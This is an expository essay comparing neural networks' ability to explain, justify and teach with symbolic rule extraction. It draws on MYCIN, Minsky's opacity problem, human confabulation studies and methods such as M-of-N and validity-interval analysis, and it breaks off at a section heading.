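# Whether neural networks can explain what they know and learn through dialogue, compared with extracting rules from them

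## Knowledge in weights, knowledge in rules, and the argument against networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following instructions that someone wrote for it. Neural networks recognise faces, transcribe speech and run chatbots. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, sometimes billions of them, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them. Older AI programs stored their knowledge as written rules that anyone could read.

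Critics of neural networks conclude from this difference that a system whose knowledge consists of numbers cannot explain or justify what it does, teach anyone else to do it, or learn through discussion. They hold that it could do these things only if someone first turned the numbers into explicit rules, statements such as "if A and B, then C" that people or programs can read, check and pass on. Researchers call this rule extraction. The dispute is older than today's language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. These models have changed the dispute because they answer questions in fluent prose and so at least appear to explain themselves.

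### Units, weights and training

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes a neural network as many simple units, each holding a number called its activation. The units are joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. One unit influences another by an amount equal to the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them, so a positive weight pushes the second unit's activation up and a negative weight pushes it down. In the most common design, the receiving unit adds up these influences and responds if the total passes a threshold.

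In an invented example, a bank approves loans using a network with one deciding unit. The network has three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: whether the applicant has a steady income, owns a home, and has missed payments in the past. Their weights are +2, +1 and −3, and the unit approves the loan if the weighted total is more than 1.5. Someone with a steady income and a home scores 3 and gets the loan. If they have also missed payments, they score 0 and are refused. The 1s and 0s are activations, which vary between applicants, but the weights stay fixed after training.

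There are only eight possible applicants, so anyone can work out what the network does. It approves people who have a steady income and no missed payments. Owning a home never changes the outcome, even though its weight is not zero. So even in a network this small, no single weight represents a fact about lending. The rule depends on the three weights and the threshold together.

A training procedure presents sample inputs with the right outputs and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) considered this the most striking break with earlier AI, because the builder supplies a history of cases and no rules from any theory of the subject. Most networks also have hidden units between input and output. The training examples do not specify what values these units should take, so the designer does not know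 in advance what they will respond to.

In all but very small networks, what a person would call one piece of knowledge is usually distributed, meaning that it is spread over many weights or units, none of which represents all of it. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) give the example of Word2Vec, a network trained on text, which encodes the word "airplane" as a list of 300 numbers. Its designers did not assign any of these numbers to a particular feature, such as wings or engines.

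This causes practical problems. Dreyfus and Dreyfus retell a story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. It did well on photographs not used in training, then failed completely on a fresh batch. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the ones without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story is a legend, as they say themselves, and proves nothing. But a 2021 column in *Communications of the ACM* by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati cites a medical study of a similar case, in which a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma went wrong when surgeons' ink marks appeared on the skin next to harmless moles. Neither system contained a rule that people could read to find out that it relied on shadows or ink.

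### Rules that anyone can read

An expert system would store the bank's policy as a line of text: if the applicant has a steady income and no missed payments, then approve. When the facts match the "if" part, the program carries out the "then" part. When the program gets a case wrong, the programmer adds a rule. Programmers built many such systems in the 1970s and 1980s, including MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections.

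Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that building programs from rules worked well for a while. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he wrote that as rules accumulate, each new one is more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways, and that the program has no good answer when a case doesn't exactly fit any rule. A successful commercial system of the time ran on a few hundred rules.

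Within those limits, written rules are convenient. To explain a refusal, the program can print the rule it applied. A new clerk can learn the rule in a minute, the applicant can dispute it, and the manager can delete it. Smolensky, who was arguing for networks, explained why science and law rely on knowledge in this form: many people can access it, different people can check whether a conclusion follows and reach the same verdict, and a novice can use it to begin a task with almost no experience, and so start gaining some. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that someone can correct one item without retraining a whole model, and that an item can carry a record of where it came from.

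A post on the blog of Communications of the ACM illustrates the contrast with two imaginary programs that both work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has definitions of addition and multiplication, so it can handle any other sum and explain its steps. The other gets the right answer without the definitions and, according to the post, can do neither. But the example conflates handling new sums with explaining the steps, which are separate abilities. Many people can do long division correctly on any numbers without being able to say why it works.

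### Minsky's problem of opacity

Minsky was no partisan of rules. His essay scolds both camps and argues for machines that combine their methods. But of all the limitations of networks that he listed, he called one the most serious, and named it the problem of opacity: the knowledge in a network's "numerical coefficients is not accessible outside that net". (The coefficients are the weights.)

Minsky thought the problem gets worse as representations become more distributed. If a single unit represents a concept, another system can find that unit and reason about it, which isn't possible when the concept is spread across the network. He believed this would damage learning as well as explanation. When an answer turns out well, a learner needs to work out which of its ideas contributed, which is hard if those ideas aren't represented separately. It is also hard to improve on a hypothesis that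 the learner never formulated. He therefore expected large, uniform networks to stop improving at some size unless they developed clear internal representations of their new sub-concepts.

Networks have since grown enormously and kept improving, so no such ceiling has appeared yet. This does not quite refute him, because he allowed that the ceiling might be too high to matter in practice, and his prediction would not apply to a network that did form clear internal representations.

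Minsky did not think that people were in a much better position. He suspected that brains have evolved very little ability to read their own wiring. Instead, some parts of the brain build rough models of what other parts do, mostly by observing their behaviour from outside, as "miniature scientists" would. These models may be faulty or even entirely wrong, but they are still worth having if they are useful often enough. An exact model would be no better, because it would only duplicate what it described. Minsky accepted that what people seem to discover about themselves by introspection is therefore seldom genuine.

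This is a large concession, because people explain, teach and argue using brains that Minsky himself described as still mostly connectionist, that is, built like networks. So either opacity does not rule these activities out, or human explanations deserve much more suspicion than they usually get. Minsky seems to have believed both. He also thought that insisting on transparency was often pointless, because in daily life people have to add up the evidence and decide, and a full analysis would not be worth the time.

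He also did not think that written symbols guarantee clarity. Programs that work with logic sometimes convert a well-structured expression into a uniform format whose individual terms mean very little. A formula from elsewhere in his essay shows how. Suppose that at least two of four conditions, A, B, C and D, must hold. Written with "and" and "or", the requirement becomes "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D". Each pair is readable, but the idea of "at least two" appears nowhere in the formula. A reader will probably spot the pattern with four conditions, but with forty the same requirement takes 780 pairs. Rules extracted from a network may therefore be completely explicit without explaining anything to the people who read them.

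### The opacity argument

Minsky's complaint was that other systems cannot get at what a network holds. Concluding from this that networks cannot explain, justify, teach or learn from discussion takes further steps. No single author seems to have set out all of them, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

1. A trained network's knowledge is distributed over its weights.
2. A network cannot state knowledge that it holds in this way.
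3. Explaining a decision, justifying it, teaching others and learning from discussion all require knowledge that the system can state.

Therefore a network can do none of these things unless someone extracts explicit rules from it.

Kambhampati's column comes closest to making the full argument against networks. Kambhampati argues that when systems learn their own representations from raw data, there is little reason to expect people to be able to interpret their reasoning, and that systems that take no explicit advice make it harder for people to get an explanation of a decision or contest it. Kambhampati compares them to a new employee who ignores the company's standard procedures and insists on working everything out by watching. However, the column does not discuss teaching, and its proposed solution is to let AI systems accept explicit knowledge that people already have, which is different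 from extracting rules.

Premise 1 fairly describes most networks, though how far the knowledge spreads depends on the design. Diederich (1992), in *Explanation and artificial neural networks*, argued in nearly the same terms that networks encode knowledge in numeric weights throughout the system, with no explicit statement of it, and so have considerable difficulty producing explanations. But a designer could reduce this difficulty. Diederich also described a network with a built-in, explicit hierarchy of concepts and an added component that could answer a limited class of "how" questions.

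The step from "distributed over the weights" to "cannot state it" is much weaker. Minsky argued that an outsider cannot read a network's knowledge off its weights, but the argument against networks depends on the network being unable to put that knowledge into words as output. The first claim does not establish the second, since a patient can name the capital of France even though a brain surgeon could not find it by inspecting the patient's neurons.

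Gao and colleagues hold that nobody can read or cite the knowledge in a language model's parameters (mostly its weights), or move it to a different model. They also note that researchers can draw facts out of language models by giving them sentences with a blank to fill in. A correct answer is a statement of something stored in the weights. Gao and colleagues object that weights are still a bad record for others to inherit, because nobody can trace an item to its source or revise it directly. This objection applies even if the model produces very good dialogue.

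A better version of premise 2 is that a network might state many facts about the world and still be unable to state how it arrived at a particular answer. Knowledge of France is enough to report that Paris is its capital, but to report why a loan application failed, the network needs knowledge of what happened inside itself. Training on text about the world does not obviously supply that. According to *Turing* (2014), a distributed system can describe itself properly only if something maps its stored patterns to symbols, and then to language. This requirement is demanding, but it does not rule out a mapping inside the network, and Silver and Mitchell assume that people and deep networks alike hold their symbols, and the concepts behind them, in distributed patterns of activity.

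Silver and Mitchell accept the argument's claim that stated knowledge is needed. They regard symbols mainly as tools for communication, which let one agent pass knowledge to another more efficiently than direct experience would. They add that symbols help an agent describe and justify thinking that happens below the symbolic level. *When Should Learning Agents Switch to Explicit Knowledge?* (2016) draws on psychological models to make a similar point about teaching. People can explain knowledge that has taken the form of general rules, but they cannot easily put implicit knowledge into words for someone else, even though they can use it.

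The best early evidence for learning from discussion is how quickly people take instruction. In *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation*, Hadley (1990) observed that a person can follow a rule with an unfamiliar structure very soon after meeting it, and inferred that human minds have general machinery for interpreting rules. In the networks of the time, designers had to wire a rule in or train it in over a significant period, though a few later networks did take instructions. The difference was real, but it reflected the limits of one generation of designs and does not establish that a network could never have such machinery.

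Dreyfus and Dreyfus challenge premise 3 from the other side, by asking how much stated knowledge human experts use. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre. A master looks at the board and the right move comes to mind, and a master who goes back to the rules plays haltingly, like an advanced beginner. They conclude that the rules play no part in expert performance, citing the frustration of engineers who tried to get experts to state the theory behind their skill. They admit that the rival view, that experts apply rules unconsciously, can't be proved wrong. But if they are even partly right, the rule that a master gives a pupil is not the knowledge the master plays by. People also learn a good deal, from hammering a nail to holding a conversation, through trial and error and example, which weakens the claim that all teaching needs statements.

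Researchers have answered the opacity argument in three main ways. Some in effect accept it and extract rules from the networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed this work in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, believing that trained networks might not reach their full potential without some ability to explain. Others deny that explaining, justifying, teaching and discussing always depend on stated knowledge. A third group trains the network to explain itself in words, hoping it can learn to do so as human brains evidently did. In 2021, Kambhampati wrote that "Perhaps" it could, but that AI was clearly far from that point. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

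## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose a bank clerk refuses a loan because he dislikes the applicant's accent. Afterwards he looks through the file, finds two missed payments and writes them down as his reason. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone who has missed payments.

An explanation identifies what produced a decision, which in this case was the clerk's dislike of an accent. A justification gives reasons for thinking the decision was right, as the missed payments do, at least under the bank's policy. A rationalisation gives reasons that played no part in producing the decision. The missed payments are also a rationalisation, because the clerk had refused before he knew about them. A rationalisation can therefore be a good justification but not a true explanation. If the clerk had admitted to disliking the accent, he would have explained the refusal truthfully without justifying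 it.

In practice, a system can do one of two things without the other: explain a decision or justify it. An old rule-based program shows how. The third premise of the opacity argument groups the two together, among the things that require knowledge the system can state.

### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, had written rules, which neural networks lack according to the opacity argument. A doctor who wondered about one of its questions could type WHY or HOW.

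*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the mechanism. During a consultation, MYCIN recorded its goals in a tree. Each goal was something it had to find out, such as the identity of an organism. For each goal, the tree listed the rules MYCIN had tried, whether each had succeeded, and the smaller goals those rules had created. WHY moved up the tree to the goal that the current question served, and HOW moved down to the rules or answers that had settled a point. MYCIN then printed the relevant rule in English, which was fairly easy because programmers had built all the rules from a library of 60 components, each with a ready-made phrase.

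In one sample session, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN printed that the answer would help determine the category of the organism, and listed three facts already established about it, including its shape and its reaction to a standard stain. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, those facts would be "strongly suggestive evidence" for a particular family of bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN showed the rule that would use the category to identify the organism. When the doctor asked where the stain result had come from, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

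These are explanations in the strict sense rather than rationalisations, because the rules shown on the screen were the ones the program had just run.

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, then tried to teach medical students from the same rules using a tutoring program named GUIDON, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey uses one rule to show the problem: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could print this rule but not the reason for it, which is that tetracycline builds up in growing bones and blackens the child's permanent teeth. The program contained nothing about bones or teeth, or about people not wanting black teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled puzzling over the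 rule when he was new to medicine. He knew what every word meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct, which made him wonder in what sense MYCIN understood it.

The missing reason is useful because someone who knows it can judge when to break the rule. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a child's life, saving the child would matter more than avoiding stained teeth, but nothing in the rule shows how serious the drug's harm would be.

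Clancey used "explain" and "justify" more or less interchangeably. If the two are distinguished, MYCIN could explain its decisions but not justify them. Even its explanations were sometimes useless to a student learning how to diagnose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so the true explanation of why it considered one disease before another was often just that somebody had entered one rule earlier.

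Designers can add justifications to a rule-based system, but somebody has to supply the extra knowledge. Clancey wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one form of the disease, the program printed that alcoholism gives organisms in the mouth and throat access to the lungs and makes the patient susceptible to infection.

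Clancey found that doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't using them in their work. They didn't need to use them. The link between tetracycline and black teeth, for example, is the same for every child, so there is no point in working through it for each patient. Some of the reasons doctors passed on were also false. Medical students long learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that story, but the rule it helps students remember is sound.

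### Proof as justification without explanation

In mathematics, by contrast, a proof leads step by step from accepted assumptions to a theorem. If every step holds, the theorem is true, whether the mathematician found it by insight or by luck.

A recent example concerns a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. They asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. They showed that an ordinary computer could do reasonably well by reading the bit with the most influence on the answer, then the most influential of those left, and so on until the remaining bits hardly matter. The method is efficient only if there is always a bit with a fair amount of influence, which is what they conjectured. The quantum computer's chance of answering yes is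 a polynomial in the bits, with values between 0 and 1. If the computer looks at the data T times, the polynomial's degree d is at most 2T. The conjecture is that, unless the polynomial is nearly constant, some bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it.

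In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. He also didn't know how much of the work PSI's own system had done and how much the model running inside it had done. So he had very little idea how the proof had come about, but this had no bearing on whether he should believe the theorem.

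His two grounds for belief are separate, because a proof can have a certificate without any person having read it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs in the release. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without an AI's help. An AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis followed the next month, and nobody is going to read through its Lean code, which runs to 17.4 million lines according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

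A certificate justifies belief in a theorem about as firmly as anything can, provided that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Mathematicians may still not understand why the theorem is true. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, which formal arguments alone don't provide. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford wrote an exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof to help others understand it.

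Still, this is hard to reconcile with the opacity argument. A system built on a network whose weights nobody can read produced a justification that satisfied the leading experts on the subject, and nobody had first extracted rules from those weights.

### Medical and hiring decisions

No one can prove, as in mathematics, that a patient has pneumonia or that one candidate is better than another. But a doctor can justify a diagnosis with test results, symptoms and published trials, and colleagues can check these, like a proof, without knowing anything about the doctor's brain. The same evidence is equally good if a network cites it.

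But accurate evidence can mislead if it leaves out a relevant fact, whereas no further fact can make a valid proof invalid. A case for a diagnosis may be correct in every detail and still fail when somebody mentions that the patient started a new drug last week. Readers therefore have to trust that whoever assembled the case chose the evidence fairly. If the skin cancer detector that was misled by surgeons' ink had also printed a report listing real irregularities in the mole, each item would have been correct. But the detector would have classified the mole as melanoma because of the ink, and a doctor who knew that would look at the mole again. So where there is no proof, a true explanation of how a decision was made helps people judge the justification for it.

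A good track record can also justify relying on a system. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) develops this idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished in the 1940s between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. If a girl wins easily at chess, she has shown that she can play, and there is no need to ask for her reasons. Repeated correct diagnoses justify trusting a network in the same way.

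A track record covers only conditions like those of the trials. In an example the paper borrows from Leibniz, all the peoples known to the ancient world had observed that day and night follow each other within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect the same on the Arctic island of Nova Zembla. To avoid that mistake they needed a theory of how the earth moves, which shows where the regularity stops, rather than more observations from Greece and Rome. The paper calls knowledge backed by such a theory "knowledge with a rationale", and concludes that deep networks do not in general produce it, though there may be special cases. The proofs of 2026 are a very large special case, since a proof is a clear example of a rationale. The conclusion still seems right for networks that output only a diagnosis or a score.

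Hiring is harder, because fairness depends partly on what caused the decision. Suppose a company rejects a woman because of her sex and later learns that she lacked a licence the job requires. The missing licence justifies the outcome but not how the company treated her. When the dispute is about the process, the justification has to include a true explanation of the decision, not just a list of the candidate's shortcomings.

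### How well people explain themselves

All this would count heavily against networks if people could reliably explain their own decisions accurately, but Ryle doubted that they could always explain even their skills. His example, quoted in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, is a witty man who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but cannot give anyone, even himself, the recipe. Like Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Ryle thought that rules mainly serve beginners. In his view, others work out the rules afterwards by studying people who are already good at fishing, cooking or reasoning. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi similarly remarked in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without knowing how they do it.

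Ryle's wit admits that he can't answer, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described how people often do answer, and are wrong. Their paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, whose title reverses Polanyi's phrase, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Sometimes people don't notice what influenced them, and sometimes they notice it but don't realize that it had any effect.

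In their best-known study, researchers posed as market researchers in a shopping mall and asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, an effect the researchers discovered by accident. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and people rejected it as an explanation when the researchers suggested it.

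Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people report why they made a judgement, they mostly work out what would plausibly lead someone to make it. Their reports tend to be right when the real cause is also an obvious one. Minsky suspected something similar about introspection. The stockings are an extreme case, because the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair and so had none to report. A doctor who has just worked through a checklist is much better placed to say what the diagnosis was based on.

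### The double-standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics hold machines to a double standard, because human decisions are opaque too. They don't object to a legal right to an explanation, only to the idea that the explanation should expose a system's inner workings, because nobody has ever asked that of a judge. One researcher they quote believes that human credit checkers decide largely on the first few seconds and how much they like the applicant, yet a few sentences of reasons satisfy everybody. By contrast, a House of Lords committee wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation", even if that meant delaying its use.

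Zerilli and his co-authors take their positive proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one can explain behaviour in terms of physics, design, or beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, that is all her friends need to know. A description of her neurons would be far longer and would not help them decide whether she was being sensible. The proposal is that machines should give reasons like Mary's.

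Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, later argued that such an account is often enough for judging whether a decision is justified, provided it also tracks how the system behaves. It need not be faithful to how the system computes its answer. Accepting accounts on these terms is risky. Suppose a lending network relies on applicants' ethnicity, which is closely correlated with income in the bank's records. An account that mentioned only income would sound reasonable and predict most of the network's decisions, but it would hide the network's use of ethnicity, which is what a rejected applicant most needs to know. Zerilli accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations, and any case where discrimination is possible seems to be one.

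People seem to judge humans more leniently than machines. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. But the double standard might still be justified, even if it began as a mistake.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if machines may be as transparent as people, they need to be more so, because their hidden processes are different. Hidden human processes are much the same from person to person and change slowly, whereas AI systems differ in their data, goals and design, and change fast. This seems right about ordinary cases. A bank worried about its clerks' unspoken motives knows roughly what to look for, such as a bias toward well-dressed applicants. But experience with dermatologists would not lead anyone to check whether an AI system was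 diagnosing cancer from pen marks. Hill also holds that human processes are safer, since no human would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, a stock example of an AI pursuing a goal to absurd lengths. But people have decided to do terrible things to each other, so this does little to show that human processes are safe. The point about familiarity is stronger, though it would lose force as people learned more about how AI systems fail.

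Others reply that people can answer questions and take responsibility for what they say. A loan officer who says he refused an applicant because of missed payments can expect trouble if he approves someone with the same record next week. Some philosophers therefore think that giving a reason is partly a commitment to act on it in future, so even an inaccurate reason can become accurate. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment in which psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to justify their choice. Most people didn't notice, and sincerely defended the face they had rejected. When they later chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended, so their reasons helped predict this choice even though they didn't explain the first one.

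This does set people apart from a common kind of explanation software, a separate program that describes a network's decisions but cannot change the network. It less clearly sets them apart from a language model, because the model's explanation becomes part of the text it works from, at least until the conversation ends. The machine doesn't have to bear responsibility either, since a court can hold a bank to account for its network's decisions just as it can for its clerks'. Testers can also give a network the same loan file a thousand times with one detail changed, which wouldn't be practical with a clerk.

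### What remains of the third premise

To justify a decision, a system must be able to state what it knows about the case, such as the steps of a proof or a patient's test results. A network doesn't need to describe its weights to do this, just as a doctor doesn't need to describe neurons. The exception is a dispute about whether the process was fair, which can't be settled without knowing what produced the decision.

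Explaining a decision is more demanding than justifying it, because the explanation has to be true. It can be short and leave out the mechanism, as the clerk's would if he told the truth about the accent. It also doesn't have to come from the system that made the decision, so engineers who analyse a network could provide it. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model can explain its own decisions, since a fluent model might be doing what the shoppers did.

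Rule extraction, which the opacity argument proposes as a remedy, can explain a network's decision without justifying it. Suppose a network had learned from thousands of prescriptions to avoid tetracycline for young children. Perfect extraction would recover the rule MYCIN already had, but a parent who asked what was wrong with the drug would still not learn from that rule that it can discolor developing teeth.

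## Reading rules from a network's weights

The most direct way to extract rules is to look inside the network and work out which inputs make each unit respond. Each unit becomes a rule, and the rules chain together from the inputs to the answer. Researchers call such methods decompositional. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on these and other approaches. The first method appeared in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then faded until deep learning revived it. Most methods suit only shallow networks, which have few layers between input and output.

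### From one unit to a rule

For example, a unit might have four inputs, A, B, C and D, each either on (1) or off (0), with weights of 6.2, 6.0, 5.8 and 1.1. It fires when the weighted sum exceeds 9. No single input is enough, since even A contributes only 6.2. Any two of A, B and C are enough, because the weakest pair, B and C, adds up to 11.8. D never makes a difference, because adding it to one other input brings the total to at most 7.3. The unit therefore fires when at least two of A, B and C are on. This is an m-of-n rule, which is met when at least m of n listed conditions hold.

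A program can find the rule by subset search. It tries each input alone, then every pair, every triple and so on, and writes down a rule whenever a set of inputs is enough to fire the unit, whatever the values of the other inputs. Here it finds "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". It discards larger sets, such as A, B and D, because a shorter rule already covers them. Inputs with negative weights require a second search. Such an input can keep the unit from firing when a set would otherwise be enough, so the rule may have to require that input to be off.

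The result is exact as long as every input is fully on or fully off. But the number of sets to search doubles with each added input, so ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. Even a perfect search can produce an unreadable list. As with the "at least two" formula from Minsky's essay, a unit that computes "at least 5 of 10" needs a separate rule for each way of choosing five inputs from ten, or 252 rules. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes an earlier attempt by Saito and Nakano to limit the search by allowing at most four conditions per rule. They still got more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 output units.

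Allowing the phrase "at least" in rules removes much of this bulk. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) gives a quick and exact test for a unit whose weights are all positive. The unit computes "at least k of n" if its k smallest weights together reach the threshold and its k − 1 largest do not. With only A, B and C as inputs and k = 2, the two smallest weights total 11.8 and the largest is 6.2, so the unit computes "at least 2 of 3".

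If D is added, the test fails for every k, even though D is irrelevant. The program that Liu and colleagues built around the test would then split the problem into a case with A on and a case with A off, and arrive at "A and (B or C), or B and C". That formula is correct but obscures the simpler rule, "at least 2 of A, B and C". They report a worse example, in which a unit computes "at least 3 of 6" but has a negligible seventh input, and the program produces a nested formula several lines long. In the worst case, the splitting also takes exponential time.

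### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from their subset search were often fragments of m-of-n rules. Their M-of-N method looks for m-of-n rules directly and can tolerate clutter like D. Here is how it would work on the invented unit.

1. Group similar weights. The program keeps merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. A and B differ by 0.2, and so do B and C, so if the program measures from neighbour to neighbour these three form a group and D stays on its own.
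2. Average each group. A, B and C now all have a weight of 6.0, and D keeps its 1.1.
3. Drop groups that cannot matter. A, B and C together contribute 0, 6, 12 or 18. Adding 1.1 never carries any of these totals past 9, so D goes. The program also runs through the training examples and drops any group that none of them needs.
4. Refit the threshold. The program freezes the weights and trains the thresholds again, to make up for the earlier changes. In this case 9 still works.
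5. Write the rule. The unit fires if 6.0 times the number of true inputs among A, B and C exceeds 9.
6. Simplify. One true input gives 6 and two give 12, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of A, B and C".

Averaging can introduce errors. If the threshold were 12.1, A and B would fire the original unit with a total of 12.2, while B and C would not. After averaging, both pairs total 12.0, so no new threshold can separate them. But the method is much faster than subset search. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs to a unit, whereas each extra input can double the running time of subset search.

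The method also needs a suitable network. Towell and Shavlik used networks built by KBANN, a program that turns a rough set of rules into a network before training, so every hidden unit starts out representing a named concept. The method assumes that training leaves this meaning mostly intact and that each unit ends up almost fully on or off. Both assumptions held fairly well in the networks they examined. But Towell and Shavlik admitted in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the work, that the assumptions fail for networks that don't start from rules.

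In one test, Towell and Shavlik tried to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to start reading a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The rules they took from the biological literature rejected all 106, because the rules required a closer match to an idealised sequence than real promoters have. KBANN made a network from these rules, and training improved it. On new sequences, the rules extracted from the trained network were about as accurate as the network itself. They were significantly more accurate than rules from any other method in the comparison, including one that revised the original rules without a network.

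In the version Towell and Shavlik print, nine rules replace a network of 3,000 connections, while subset search produced 322 rules on average. Some of the nine still contain weights and thresholds, and Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky", but a biologist could learn from them. The trained network had learned to disregard the original rules about the twist of the DNA helix. The extracted rules also accept partial matches. Towell and Shavlik suggest this is because the protein can bond with the DNA at several sites, and the promoter can work if enough of those bonds form. If so, the "at least m of n" form of the rules describes both the network and the chemistry.

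Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. On the training examples, it was 99% for promoters and 93% for a second task, finding the points where cells cut superfluous DNA out of a gene. But when the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time on promoters and 31% on the second task. Someone investigating a mistake by the network would therefore usually be reading rules that don't produce it. The disagreement can be useful to someone who just wants good rules. Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes quirks the network picked up from its training examples, and on the second task the rules did slightly better than the network on new sequences.

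### Proving that a rule holds

In the mid-1990s, Thrun took a different approach, called validity-interval analysis, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. It tests a proposed rule by looking for a contradiction, and it does not require a unit to stand for anything or to be fully on or off.

The program assigns each unit a range that its activation must fall within. The input ranges come from the "if" part of the rule, and the output range comes from assuming the opposite of the "then" part. The program then works forwards and backwards through the layers, using the weights to narrow each range. If some unit has no possible value left, no input can satisfy the "if" part and still get a different answer, so the rule is true of the network.

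To test the rule "if A and B, then the unit fires" on the invented unit, the program sets A and B to 1 and lets C and D take any value from 0 to 1. The sum must then lie between 12.2 and 19.1. The unit would fail to fire only if the sum were 9 or less, which is impossible, so this one test proves the rule for infinitely many inputs. To test "if A, then the unit fires", the program sets only A to 1 and lets the other inputs vary. The sum can now be as low as 6.2, so the program finds no contradiction and cannot prove the rule.

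The program never certifies a false rule, but in a larger network it can fail to find a contradiction even when the rule is true. It handles one layer of weights at a time, so it may allow for combinations of hidden activations that no actual input produces.

Thrun trained a network to predict the position of a robot arm with five joints, then extracted rules about which joint angles would keep the arm from hitting its table. The program began with a single set of angles and widened each joint's range as long as it could prove that the answer stayed the same. One rule was that the arm is safe if its second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and its third at no more than 27.3. That rule covers 17.1% of all possible positions.

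Few rules were that general. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough for half, which doesn't fit these figures. Each rule covers a box with straight sides, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so the space beside it needs ever smaller boxes, and no finite number can fill it completely. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn every network into a compact and accurate set of rules, and wrote that networks are "their own best description". Minsky similarly remarked that an exact model of a mind would only duplicate it.

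### How hard exact extraction is

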